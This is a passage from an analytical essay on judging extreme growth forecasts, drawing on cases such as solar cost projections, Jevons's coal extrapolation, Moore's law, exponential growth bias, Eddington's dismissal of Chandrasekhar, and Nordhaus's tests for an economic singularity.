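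About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one jump of this size. That is an upper bound for technology in general, because the group chose many of the trends hoping to find jumps. The average rate was about one large jump per trend per thousand years, which would give any twenty-year forecast about a 2% chance of including one. The modern rate is probably higher, since most of the jumps came after 1800. Trends that had stayed linear or exponential were about half as likely to contain a jump of any size as trends that had switched between the two.

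A forecaster could have anticipated some of the jumps by tracking the right quantity. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Trends in aircraft speeds did not point to this, but someone tracking rockets could have foreseen it, because rockets had been improving faster than aircraft and any unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean.

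Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. If this pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume the old growth rate will resume afterwards. But Grace and her colleagues were looking for sudden advances, so their study does not estimate how often progress suddenly stalls.

### Solar power

Extrapolation beat the official projections of solar power costs. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 scenarios from the large energy-economy models that inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The projected fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 averaged 2.6% a year and never reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

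The table converts these rates into the total fall over ten years. It also includes two simple forecasts based on the trend since 1980, over which solar panels had been getting 10% cheaper a year. One forecast continues that trend, and the other reduces the rate of decline by a tenth each year.

| Projection for 2010–2020 | Fall in cost |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the 2,905 scenarios | 23% |
| Most optimistic scenarios | under 46% |
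| Damped trend | about 46% |
| Undamped trend | 65% |
| Actual | 80% |

The plain trend came closest, and damping it would have made the forecast worse. Modellers call their figures projections under stated assumptions, not forecasts, but governments use them to plan. Extrapolation has also done well when the forecast was made in advance. Way and colleagues point to a 2010 forecast, based on Wright's law, that predicted 2020 solar costs far more accurately than any of the models' projections made at the time.

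The models went wrong partly because the modellers were trying to avoid an extreme result. Many of the models contained Wright's law, which on its own made solar power so cheap that projected installation was faster than seemed physically or socially possible. The modellers added limits on the speed of construction and "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for having them. The modellers were right that solar construction must have some maximum speed, but they had to guess it, and their guesses were much too low.

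Farmer and Lafond published a forecast that started from a solar panel price of 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their formula put the median price for 2024 at about 27 cents in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly 10 cents in current money, or about 8 cents in 2013 dollars, which was well below the median but still inside the range.

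Extrapolating the amount of solar power worked less well. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if past growth continued. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar reached 16% of electricity by 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. The agency's scenario looks far too slow, but the extrapolation was much too fast, because annual growth in solar generation had dropped from over 40% to under 30%. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend.

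Wagenvoort's forecast of solar generation in 2050 allows for an eventual slowdown. He fitted an asymmetric S-curve to 120 past cases of growth and applied their common pattern to solar. His median is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much useful energy as the world now consumes from all sources. The 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000, a factor of 36. Such a wide range is reasonable for a quantity that is still growing quickly, but it is too wide to settle whether the median is plausible.

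### Jevons and British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons extrapolated Britain's coal use, including exports, at 3.5% a year. The table compares his figures, in millions of tons, with what British mines later produced.

| Year | Jevons's projection | Actual output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
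| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,607 | about 190 |

The projection was almost exact after ten years, 8% too high after twenty and 51% too high after forty. After a century it was nearly fourteen times the actual figure. Output had peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons.

Jevons did not believe his figures for the twentieth century. Added together, they implied that Britain would burn about 100 billion tons of coal by 1970, more than the 83 billion that the geologist Edward Hull thought miners could reach. Jevons correctly concluded, by modus tollens, that growth would have to slow within a century as ever deeper mines made coal more expensive.

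Jevons's explanation was mostly wrong. When output peaked, Britain had mined only about a tenth of Hull's 83 billion tons since 1861. Foreign customers later turned to other suppliers, engines and furnaces became more efficient, and ships, trains and homes switched to oil, gas and electricity. Jevons had considered substitutes for coal and dismissed them. He had also argued that more efficient engines would increase coal use by making steam power cheaper, which had been true for most of his lifetime. A forecaster who accepted his whole argument would have expected a crippling energy shortage, but Britain found other sources.

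Farmer and Lafond's simple formula shows how little support Jevons's later figures had. Reliable statistics on British coal went back only to 1854, so he had about ten years of data for a hundred-year forecast. With yearly shocks of 5%, roughly what those statistics show, the typical error after a century is a factor of 5. A fourteenfold error is then only 1.6 standard deviations, which is not surprising. The formula comes from technology costs and nobody has tested it over such a long period, but it would have been a better guide than the single line in Jevons's table.

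### What the better forecasts had in common

How far ahead the forecasts looked explains much of the difference between these cases. Jevons's projection was good for ten or twenty years and von Foerster's for thirty, but both were useless far beyond the period the data could support. A sensible default is to trust an extrapolation about as far ahead as the steady trend reaches back, and to widen the forecast range quickly after that.

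Extrapolation has worked best for the cost or performance of a single unit, such as a watt of solar capacity or a transistor. Many separate improvements contribute to such a trend, and one can take over when another runs out. The total amount of something people use also depends on how much they want and what they could use instead. British coal output, world population and solar generation are all totals, and each fell below its exponential or hyperbolic curve while the planet still had room for more.

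Even for unit costs, the source of the improvement matters. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much after inflation as they did 140 years ago. Mining technology has improved enormously, but companies use up the most accessible deposits first, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Solar panels use sunlight, which does not become harder to collect as people collect more of it. A forecaster who knew this in 1980 would have had a reason, independent of the curve, to expect solar panels to get cheaper but not coal.

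### How far the record reaches

Some extrapolations have correctly predicted results that would once have sounded absurd. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He forecast that this would continue for ten years, taking the number from about 60 to 65,000. Chips came close to that, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and a processor that Apple released in 2021 had 57 billion. That is 24.6 doublings in fifty years, compared with the 25 implied by Moore's 1975 rate.

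Moore's law held partly because chip companies treated it as a target and planned their investment around it. Some related trends ended, including the rapid rise in processor clock speeds, which stopped around 2005. Still, the number of transistors per chip grew 25-million-fold, so the size of a predicted change is not in itself a good reason to reject the prediction.

This evidence covers only extreme levels reached at familiar rates of change. In 2021 the number of transistors was still doubling about every two years, as it had in 1975. Forecasts of explosive economic growth predict a rate that no national economy has ever sustained, and the back-tests provide almost no evidence about such forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's method assumes a constant trend and measures forecast errors under that assumption. In most of their series, costs fell by less than 10% a year, so even a twenty-year forecast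 predicted less than a tenfold change.

There are few documented cases in which a forecaster could have extrapolated an acceleration. Grace describes one from shipbuilding. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola that would have become infinite in the late 1860s. In the 1850s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. The hyperbolic trend failed soon afterwards. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

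A handful of such cases cannot establish how often an acceleration continues. Even if a researcher examined 53 independent trends and none ended in explosive growth, the true frequency could still be as high as 5%. Real trends are also not independent, since many depend on the same world economy, which has been through the Industrial Revolution only once.

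## Weighing the model against the implausibility of its result

A model's result may still seem absurd after a forecaster has checked the equation, the cause of the growth, its limits and the record of similar forecasts. That impression is some evidence against the result, because it draws on the forecaster's knowledge of how the world usually behaves. But it also depends on the forecaster's intuition about where growth leads, and in experiments most people judge this poorly.

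### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of an exponentially growing series and asked them to estimate a later value. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it. Researchers call this tendency to underestimate "exponential growth bias".

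A typical series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

αe^(βb)

where α is one or slightly more, and β is typically below 0.2. People knew that they had to keep multiplying, but they multiplied by far too little. Asking them to go one year at a time did not help, because they used the same low factor at every step.

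In a 1978 experiment, people underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, gave 128 psychology students at Leiden the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. For the series ending in 148, the correct continuation was about 8,100. The formulas fitted to each group's answers give about 780 for students who saw three numbers, about 440 for those who saw five, and about 320 for those who saw seven. This is probably because people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers.

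Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed", so its exact percentages may be unreliable. Low answers can also be sensible, because real-world growth usually slows and someone who guesses low may be allowing for that. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, ruled out this explanation by giving 99 students all the information they needed. One question was how much saving $400 a month at 10% interest would come to after 40 years. The median answer was $223,000 from students working in their heads and $211,200 from students with calculators. Both were about $2.2 million too low, less than a tenth of the correct figure. Most of the students with calculators had totaled the deposits and added 10% once.

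The same kind of error may cost people money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone might say $1,200 and 20%, but the debt shrinks every month, so $200 in charges implies a rate of 35%. The rate given was too low for 98% of respondents, and households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less. McKenzie and Liersch point out that these people may have forgotten that the debt shrinks, which is a different mistake from underestimating exponential growth.

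*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run in the United States in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In another, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those who estimated it in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who estimated it in a single step, and they were more willing to support a lockdown.

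The stepwise method improved people's arithmetic, but they could not use it to judge whether cases would keep doubling. Five doublings in the 15 days after 23 March would have been a 32-fold increase. Confirmed American cases rose about ninefold, so someone who had multiplied perfectly would have forecast more than three times the actual number.

How growth is displayed also affects how well people estimate it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment during the pandemic, 122 participants badly underestimated growth on ordinary graphs but came close to the correct values on graphs with a logarithmic scale. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people also do much better with a falling series, which is another argument for plotting the inverse of a population, as Yakovenko does.

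A forecaster can avoid the bias by calculating. An economy growing 30% a year for thirty years ends up 2,600 times as large. People startled by that number may have good reasons to doubt that 30% growth could last thirty years, and they should count those reasons. But the size of the number is no further evidence against the forecast, because it follows arithmetically from the rate and the period.

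### Eddington and the collapsing star

Experts who calculate correctly can still be wrong about what is absurd. In the summer of 1930, the 19-year-old physicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar worked out how heavy a white dwarf can be while on a voyage from India to Europe. A white dwarf is the small, dense remnant of a star that has used up its fuel. The pressure of its electrons holds it up, because quantum mechanics does not allow two electrons to occupy the same state. *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (2017) explains that this pressure normally rises faster than gravity as the star shrinks, so the shrinking stops. Chandrasekhar realised that in a heavy enough star the electrons move at close to the speed of light, so the pressure rises no faster than gravity. Above a limiting mass, now put at 1.44 times the mass of the sun, a white dwarf cannot exist.

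Chandrasekhar presented an exact version of the theory to the Royal Astronomical Society in January 1935. Arthur Eddington, the most eminent astrophysicist in Britain, spoke directly after him. In a passage that Salem Press quotes, Eddington recognised that the formula implied a heavy star would go on radiating and contracting until it was a few kilometres across and its gravity held in its own radiation. This is roughly a black hole in modern terms. Eddington took it as almost a *reductio ad absurdum* of the formula. According to MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute*, he told the meeting that nature ought to have some law against a star's "behaving in this absurd way". At Harvard the next year he called the idea "stellar buffoonery" and argued by modus tollens that it was enough to show that something was wrong with the formula.

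Eddington also argued that Chandrasekhar had made an error by combining relativity with a quantum theory that did not allow for it. Other physicists could check this claim, and it did not hold up. Chandrasekhar and Christian Møller showed that Eddington's own methods led to the formula he rejected. Rudolf Peierls proved one of the points Eddington had doubted, and in 1942 Peierls, Paul Dirac and Maurice Pryce wrote that his objection seemed to rest mainly on a misunderstanding.

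Many of Eddington's colleagues shared his instinct. Lev Landau derived a critical mass independently but, according to *On the Critical Mass*, did not believe it existed in nature. William McCrea, who was at the 1935 meeting, later admitted that he had found Eddington's arguments superficially satisfying and had not pursued the matter. Niels Bohr's circle in Copenhagen could not make sense of Eddington's objections, but Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli said they were too busy to join the dispute.

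Eddington wanted all stars to end as white dwarfs. *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* (2022) calls this almost correct, though for the wrong reasons. The great majority of stars do end this way, because they lose much of their mass as they age. Chandrasekhar himself suggested in 1935 that a heavy star would shed mass until it was below the limit.

Eddington had good reason to look for a mistake in a formula with such a strange result. But his sense of how stars behave came from ordinary stars, and nobody had watched one collapse. When the physicists who looked for the mistake could not find it, he should have begun to doubt his intuition. Still, the case gives growth forecasters limited encouragement. Chandrasekhar's limit followed from two well-tested theories, relativity and quantum mechanics, and several people derived it independently. An equation fitted to past output or population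 has much weaker support. Eddington's mistake is also famous because the absurd result was true, while correct dismissals of bad theories get little attention, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often absurd results are true.

### When the sense of absurdity can be trusted

In the 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky named the habit of dismissing whatever seems too strange the "absurdity heuristic". The heuristic works well in everyday life, where anyone who says they saw an egg unscramble itself is almost certainly wrong. Yudkowsky thinks it fails when people know enough about the underlying laws to calculate the answer. An object that rises when released seems absurd because most things fall, but someone who understands density can work out that a helium balloon will rise. He also thinks the heuristic fails over long periods, because the surface features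 of life change so much in fifty years. Much of the twentieth century would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, yet none of it broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew. He thinks people who used absurdity to predict the last few centuries would have done better to say they did not know.

This is a good reason to distrust the heuristic when predicting the distant future, but Yudkowsky counts only the strange things that happened. Many more strange predictions, such as von Foerster's, came to nothing, and the heuristic was right about those.

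Scott Alexander has argued for taking extreme forecasts seriously, but in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he defends ignoring clever arguments. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Alexander found the books convincing, then the rebuttals, and then Velikovsky's replies. He concluded that on subjects he did not know well, his failure to find a flaw in an argument was hardly evidence that it was right.

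Some invented numbers show how strong this point is. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 startling arguments are sound, and that a careful reader finds a fault in 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. The reader is left with 45 sound arguments and 190 flawed ones, so an argument that survives has only a 19% chance of being sound. That is still nearly four times the initial 5%, and much too high to treat as zero. The common-sense reply to a startling forecast supports giving it a low probability, and the forecaster then has to work out what follows from that probability.

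### Combining the model with the doubt

The chance of an extreme result is the sum of two parts. The result may happen because the model is right, or it may happen although the model is wrong:

P(result) = P(model) × P(result | model) + P(not model) × P(result | not model)

The vertical bar means "if". Suppose a forecaster gives the model a 30% chance of being right, thinks the result 90% likely if it is, and thinks the result only 2% likely otherwise. Then

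P(result) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.27 + 0.014 ≈ 0.28

The forecaster thinks the model is probably wrong and the result will probably not happen, but a 28% chance is well worth planning for. Preparation that would prevent the harm from the result is worth paying for if it costs less than about 28% of that harm.

The table shows how the answer changes with the chance that the model is right. The result is still 90% likely if it is.

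| Chance that the model is right | Result 2% likely if the model is wrong | Result 20% likely if the model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% |
| 30% | 28% | 41% |
| 50% | 46% | 55% |

When a model deserves little trust, the probability we assign to its result depends almost entirely on considerations other than the model. People who have refuted a model often don't estimate this probability, and so treat it as zero without giving a reason.

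The formula also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that the result has at most a 2% chance overall cannot give the model more than 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2%. This is the probabilistic version of Moore's reply about his breakfast, and it is valid, but it commits the sceptic to a strong claim about the model that other people can examine. If the sceptic looks at the equation, the data and the mechanism and cannot justify giving the model less than a 20% chance, then 2% was too low for the result.

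People may object that numbers like 0.3 are made up. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this by comparing the dangers of AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to rely on experts' imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The essay argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. It considers the objection called Pascal's mugging, that anyone could then demand anything by threatening a big enough disaster, however improbable. It replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. The same is true of 28%. The objection is strong against a forecaster who thinks the chance is one in a billion and relies on the size of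 the outcome to make up for it.

### What a good fit adds to the odds

A model that matches a long stretch of history may seem to deserve much more than 30%. How much the match should count depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The exponential and logistic curves tabulated earlier both start at 100, initially grow by 2% a year, and are still within 1% of each other after twenty years. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two equally likely and collects twenty yearly figures, each with a typical error of 5%. Even if every figure falls exactly on the exponential, the data are only 1.09 times as probable under the exponential as under the logistic, so the odds move from 50:50 to about 52:48.

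The same data would be strong evidence against a straight line that starts at 100 and rises by 2 each year. They are almost 50 times as probable under the exponential as under the line, so even odds would become about 98:2. The fit is therefore good evidence that growth has been exponential so far, but it barely helps predict whether growth will slow, because someone who expects a later slowdown would have predicted nearly the same figures.

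A longer record of the same kind does not necessarily help. If the rival hypothesis is that growth will follow the curve until now and slow afterwards, the likelihood ratio is exactly one, however many centuries the data cover. The odds then depend on the forecaster's prior, including any knowledge of mechanisms and limits. Since one could propose a slowdown starting at any date, a forecaster who takes this rival seriously needs a reason to expect the slowdown soon. Demographers in 1960 had such a reason, because birth rates had already fallen in the countries that industrialised first.

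### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford applied the same formula to very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report which concludes that some catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

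P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than an event that rare.

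Flaws are common enough to matter. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues identify three ways an argument can go wrong. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The calculation may contain an error, like the wrong fraction printed in von Foerster's paper.

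A safety study for a particle collider on Long Island put the chance that it would destroy the earth below two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the study estimated. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the earth and other bodies had survived similar natural collisions, but no one would have been there to notice if the earth had been destroyed. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

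Ord and colleagues say their correction matters little when the original estimate is moderate, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds when the argument is very probably sound, as a careful safety study in physics may be. But a growth model can easily have a 70% chance of being wrong, and then the correction turns an estimate of 90% into 28%.

The correction is largest for forecasts that are nearly certain, in either direction. Roodman's fitted model gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that world output never explodes. If there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that his equation is wrong, and an even chance of no explosion in that case, the overall chance of no explosion would be at least 1 in 2,000. Roodman doesn't believe the 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure either. It describes what the equation implies and shouldn't be used as the actual probability that world output never explodes.

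A single flaw is less likely to ruin a conclusion that an independent argument also supports. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, they added, the black holes should be unable to shed their electric charge, and if stable, neutral black holes were dangerous, they would already have destroyed dense stars. Growth forecasts rarely have such independent support. Von Foerster's and Roodman's curves reach infinity within a few decades of each other, but their agreement adds little because both are based on the same feedback from size to growth and on similar guesses about the ancient world.

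### How to set the prior

The forecaster still has to estimate how probable the extreme result was before they looked at the model. For explosive economic growth, the simplest approach is to assign a very low prior, because world output has never grown by anything like 30% a year.

Davidson replies that the same objection would have been wrong in the past. In Roodman's data, the growth rate of world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Someone who ruled out any rate far above those on record would have ruled out both 0.3% and 3%. So slow growth in the past does not rule out faster growth in the future.

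It gives less support to faster growth by 2100. The rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took about 6,400 years, and the rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500, a thirteenth as long. If the time for the next tenfold rise had shortened in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% about 40 years later, around 1940. So under the pattern that makes 30% look like the next step, growth should have reached that level more than eighty years ago. For most of the time between 1400 and 1900, anyone who expected a tenfold rise within a lifetime would also have been wrong.

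The two tenfold rises can support very different priors. If such a rise is equally likely in any century, two in 120 centuries gives about a 1% chance of another by 2100. But world output has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and growth of 3% a year would produce about three more doublings by 2100. If a rise is equally likely with each doubling, the chance of another by 2100 is roughly one in three. A forecaster who counts doublings assumes that growth speeds up because there are more people, ideas and resources, while one who counts centuries assumes that it speeds up for reasons unrelated to size. So even a prior that seems to come straight from the record depends on a view about what makes growth speed up. Both figures are extremely rough, since they rest on two events.

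Davidson uses both histories. He gives more weight to the last 150 years of steady growth when forecasting the near future, because those data are newer and better. The further ahead the forecast, the more weight he gives to the long acceleration.

Asking economists is another way to set a prior. In the best survey Davidson could find in 2021, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. About 25 years of explosive growth at the end of the century would raise the average to 10% a year. Under a normal distribution with the survey's mean and standard deviation, taken literally, the chance of an average that high is around one in three trillion. No survey of opinion could justify that much confidence, for the reason Ord and colleagues give.

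The economists did not claim such confidence. The survey did not cover outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. They were shown growth rates for 1900 to 2000 only, with no mention of the longer acceleration or AI. On average they rated their expertise on the subject at 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence that ordinary growth is the most likely outcome if nothing fundamental changes, but weak evidence about the chance of such a change. They also predate the AI systems that now carry out long programming tasks and help with research.

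### Who has the burden of proof

Many sceptics say that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the startling claim, without assigning it a probability. Courts need such a rule because they must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, but a forecaster can give a probability instead. Steady growth of 2% or 3% until 2100 is also a forecast, and it needs its own evidence.

Holden Karnofsky discussed the burden of proof in a 2021 series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. The obvious objection is that there have been many centuries and may be many more, so the chance that this one is the most important must be tiny. Karnofsky answers that people already know they live at an unusual time, since economic growth has been fast for only a couple of centuries and the computer is less than a hundred years old. He adds that sceptics also have a strange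 belief to defend. Someone who thinks humanity will spread through the galaxy, but only after 100,000 years, still places us in the last hundred-thousandth of the galaxy's history before that happens.

This is a good objection to a prior that treats all centuries alike, because nobody who knew the date would use one. It is much weaker support for any particular forecast, because a century can be unusual in many ways. The claim that this one will bring explosive growth still needs evidence about growth.

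The philosopher David Thorstad instead puts the burden of proof on those who accept the extreme outcome. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he examines the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says this claim needs extraordinary evidence because it has a low prior probability. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. For the claim to hold, such growth has to continue through several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad uses world population to show that rapid growth often slows before then.

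He adds that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold.

Thorstad is right that the whole claim should start with a low prior, because it combines several demanding claims. If AI systems have a 50% chance of speeding up their own improvement, a 50% chance of then keeping this up for one order of magnitude, and a 50% chance of then continuing for two more, the chance of all three is 12.5%. The argument about ideas is less decisive, because the drug and chip figures show what happens to the output of a fixed research effort, and Moore's law held for decades because the effort kept growing. If AI systems did the research, the effort could grow with their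 number and speed. Whether it would grow fast enough is the question about β and feedback that economists already ask about technology in general.

The argument is also weaker against more modest forecasts. In a footnote, Thorstad distinguishes the claim he is criticising from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. A decade of 30% growth does not require machines a thousand times as intelligent as people. A sceptic who applies his low prior to such a forecast has to show that it requires as much.

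Ordinary evidence can overcome a low prior. A particular set of six lottery numbers may have a one in 14 million chance of winning, yet people rightly believe a newspaper that reports those numbers as the result, because it would very rarely print them if they had not won. Evidence is strong when it would be very unlikely if the claim were false. To reach even odds, a forecaster who initially gives explosive growth a one in three chance needs observations twice as probable under explosive growth as without it. The required ratio is 99 for a forecaster who starts at 1% and 999 for one who starts at one in a thousand.

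## Choosing observations that separate continued growth from a slowdown

New data can change the probability of an extreme outcome only if the competing forecasts predict different data. A forecaster therefore has to find the first date when the curves differ by clearly more than the measurement error, and write down beforehand what each curve predicts for that date.

### When the curves come apart

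Suppose a quantity has reached 10% of a possible ceiling, and readings of it are typically off by 10%. One forecaster expects exponential growth to continue, and another expects a logistic curve with that ceiling. The table shows both curves as a share of the ceiling, with time measured in doublings of the exponential.

| Doublings from now | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic lower by | Chance that a reading falls nearer the wrong curve |
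| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 9% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 24% | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| 3 | 80% | 47% | 41% | 0.4% |

After one doubling, the gap is about the size of the noise, and anyone who picks the curve nearer the reading will be wrong about a third of the time. After two doublings, the exponential predicts 4 times today's value and the logistic 3.1 times. That gap is more than twice the noise, so a single reading starts to be useful. The forecasters could agree now that a reading well above 3.5 favors the exponential, one well below favors the logistic, and one close to 3.5 favors neither. They should also name the source of the reading and say whether later revisions count.

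These figures are slightly optimistic. If the starting value also comes from a single noisy reading, the 9% chance of error becomes 18%. If the exponential starts at the logistic's present growth rate, which is already a tenth below its early rate, the gap takes two and a half doublings to reach 23%. Averaging several readings helps if their errors are independent, but readings from the same survey often share an error.

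The test also applies only to this ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times today's value instead of 10 times, the same gap takes about five doublings to appear. A reading that falls on the exponential curve after two doublings is therefore good evidence against the lower ceiling but almost no evidence for or against the higher one.

### Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, 2021), Nordhaus looked for observations that would distinguish an approaching growth explosion from ordinary growth. In his model, the economy produces output from labour and from information capital, such as computers and software, which improves by a constant percentage each year.

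The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative costs change. If it is above one, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that its share of their costs rises. Eventually nearly all production comes from information capital, and because this capital also helps produce more of itself, growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below one, computing's share of costs shrinks, and labour limits growth however good computers become. In Nordhaus's simulation of an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years".

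He derived six tests from the theory and applied them to American data.

| Prediction | Data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Earlier studies and recent figures | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income rises | All income except labour compensation, 1948–2015 | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
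| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive, but slow |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry | Other industries, to 2014 | Negative |

The last test answers the objection that official statistics miss most of the improvement in digital technology. If they did, the firms that use the technology would seem to get more and more output from the same inputs, but Nordhaus found no broad sign of this. He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices were falling fast, and found that across 89 categories since 1929 they had shifted slightly away from them.

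Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. On the trend since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

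The share of income going to capital has since kept rising at about the pace he measured. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports official figures for labour's share of 63.9% in early 2000 and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Capital's share therefore rose from 36.1% to 47.2%, or 0.42 points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2104. Labour's share fell by 0.9 points in the last quarter alone, which would bring the date forward to about 2035 if it continued, but one quarter is far too short to establish a trend. Productivity growth is less remarkable, with output per hour up 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

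Capital's share of income accelerates in Nordhaus's own model, so a straight line is an odd way to extend it. Suppose the model starts in 2000 with capital's share at 36% and capital growing by 3% a year, net of 5% depreciation. The share at first rises by 0.6 points a year. At that constant pace it would reach 80% in about 73 years, but in the model it gets there in about 52. By 2026, the model puts capital's share at 55% and economic growth at nearly 10% a year. Comparing these figures with actual data is a sharper test than checking whether the share is rising. The actual figures are far lower, so the American economy has not been on that path since 2000. It could still be on a slower path or join one later.

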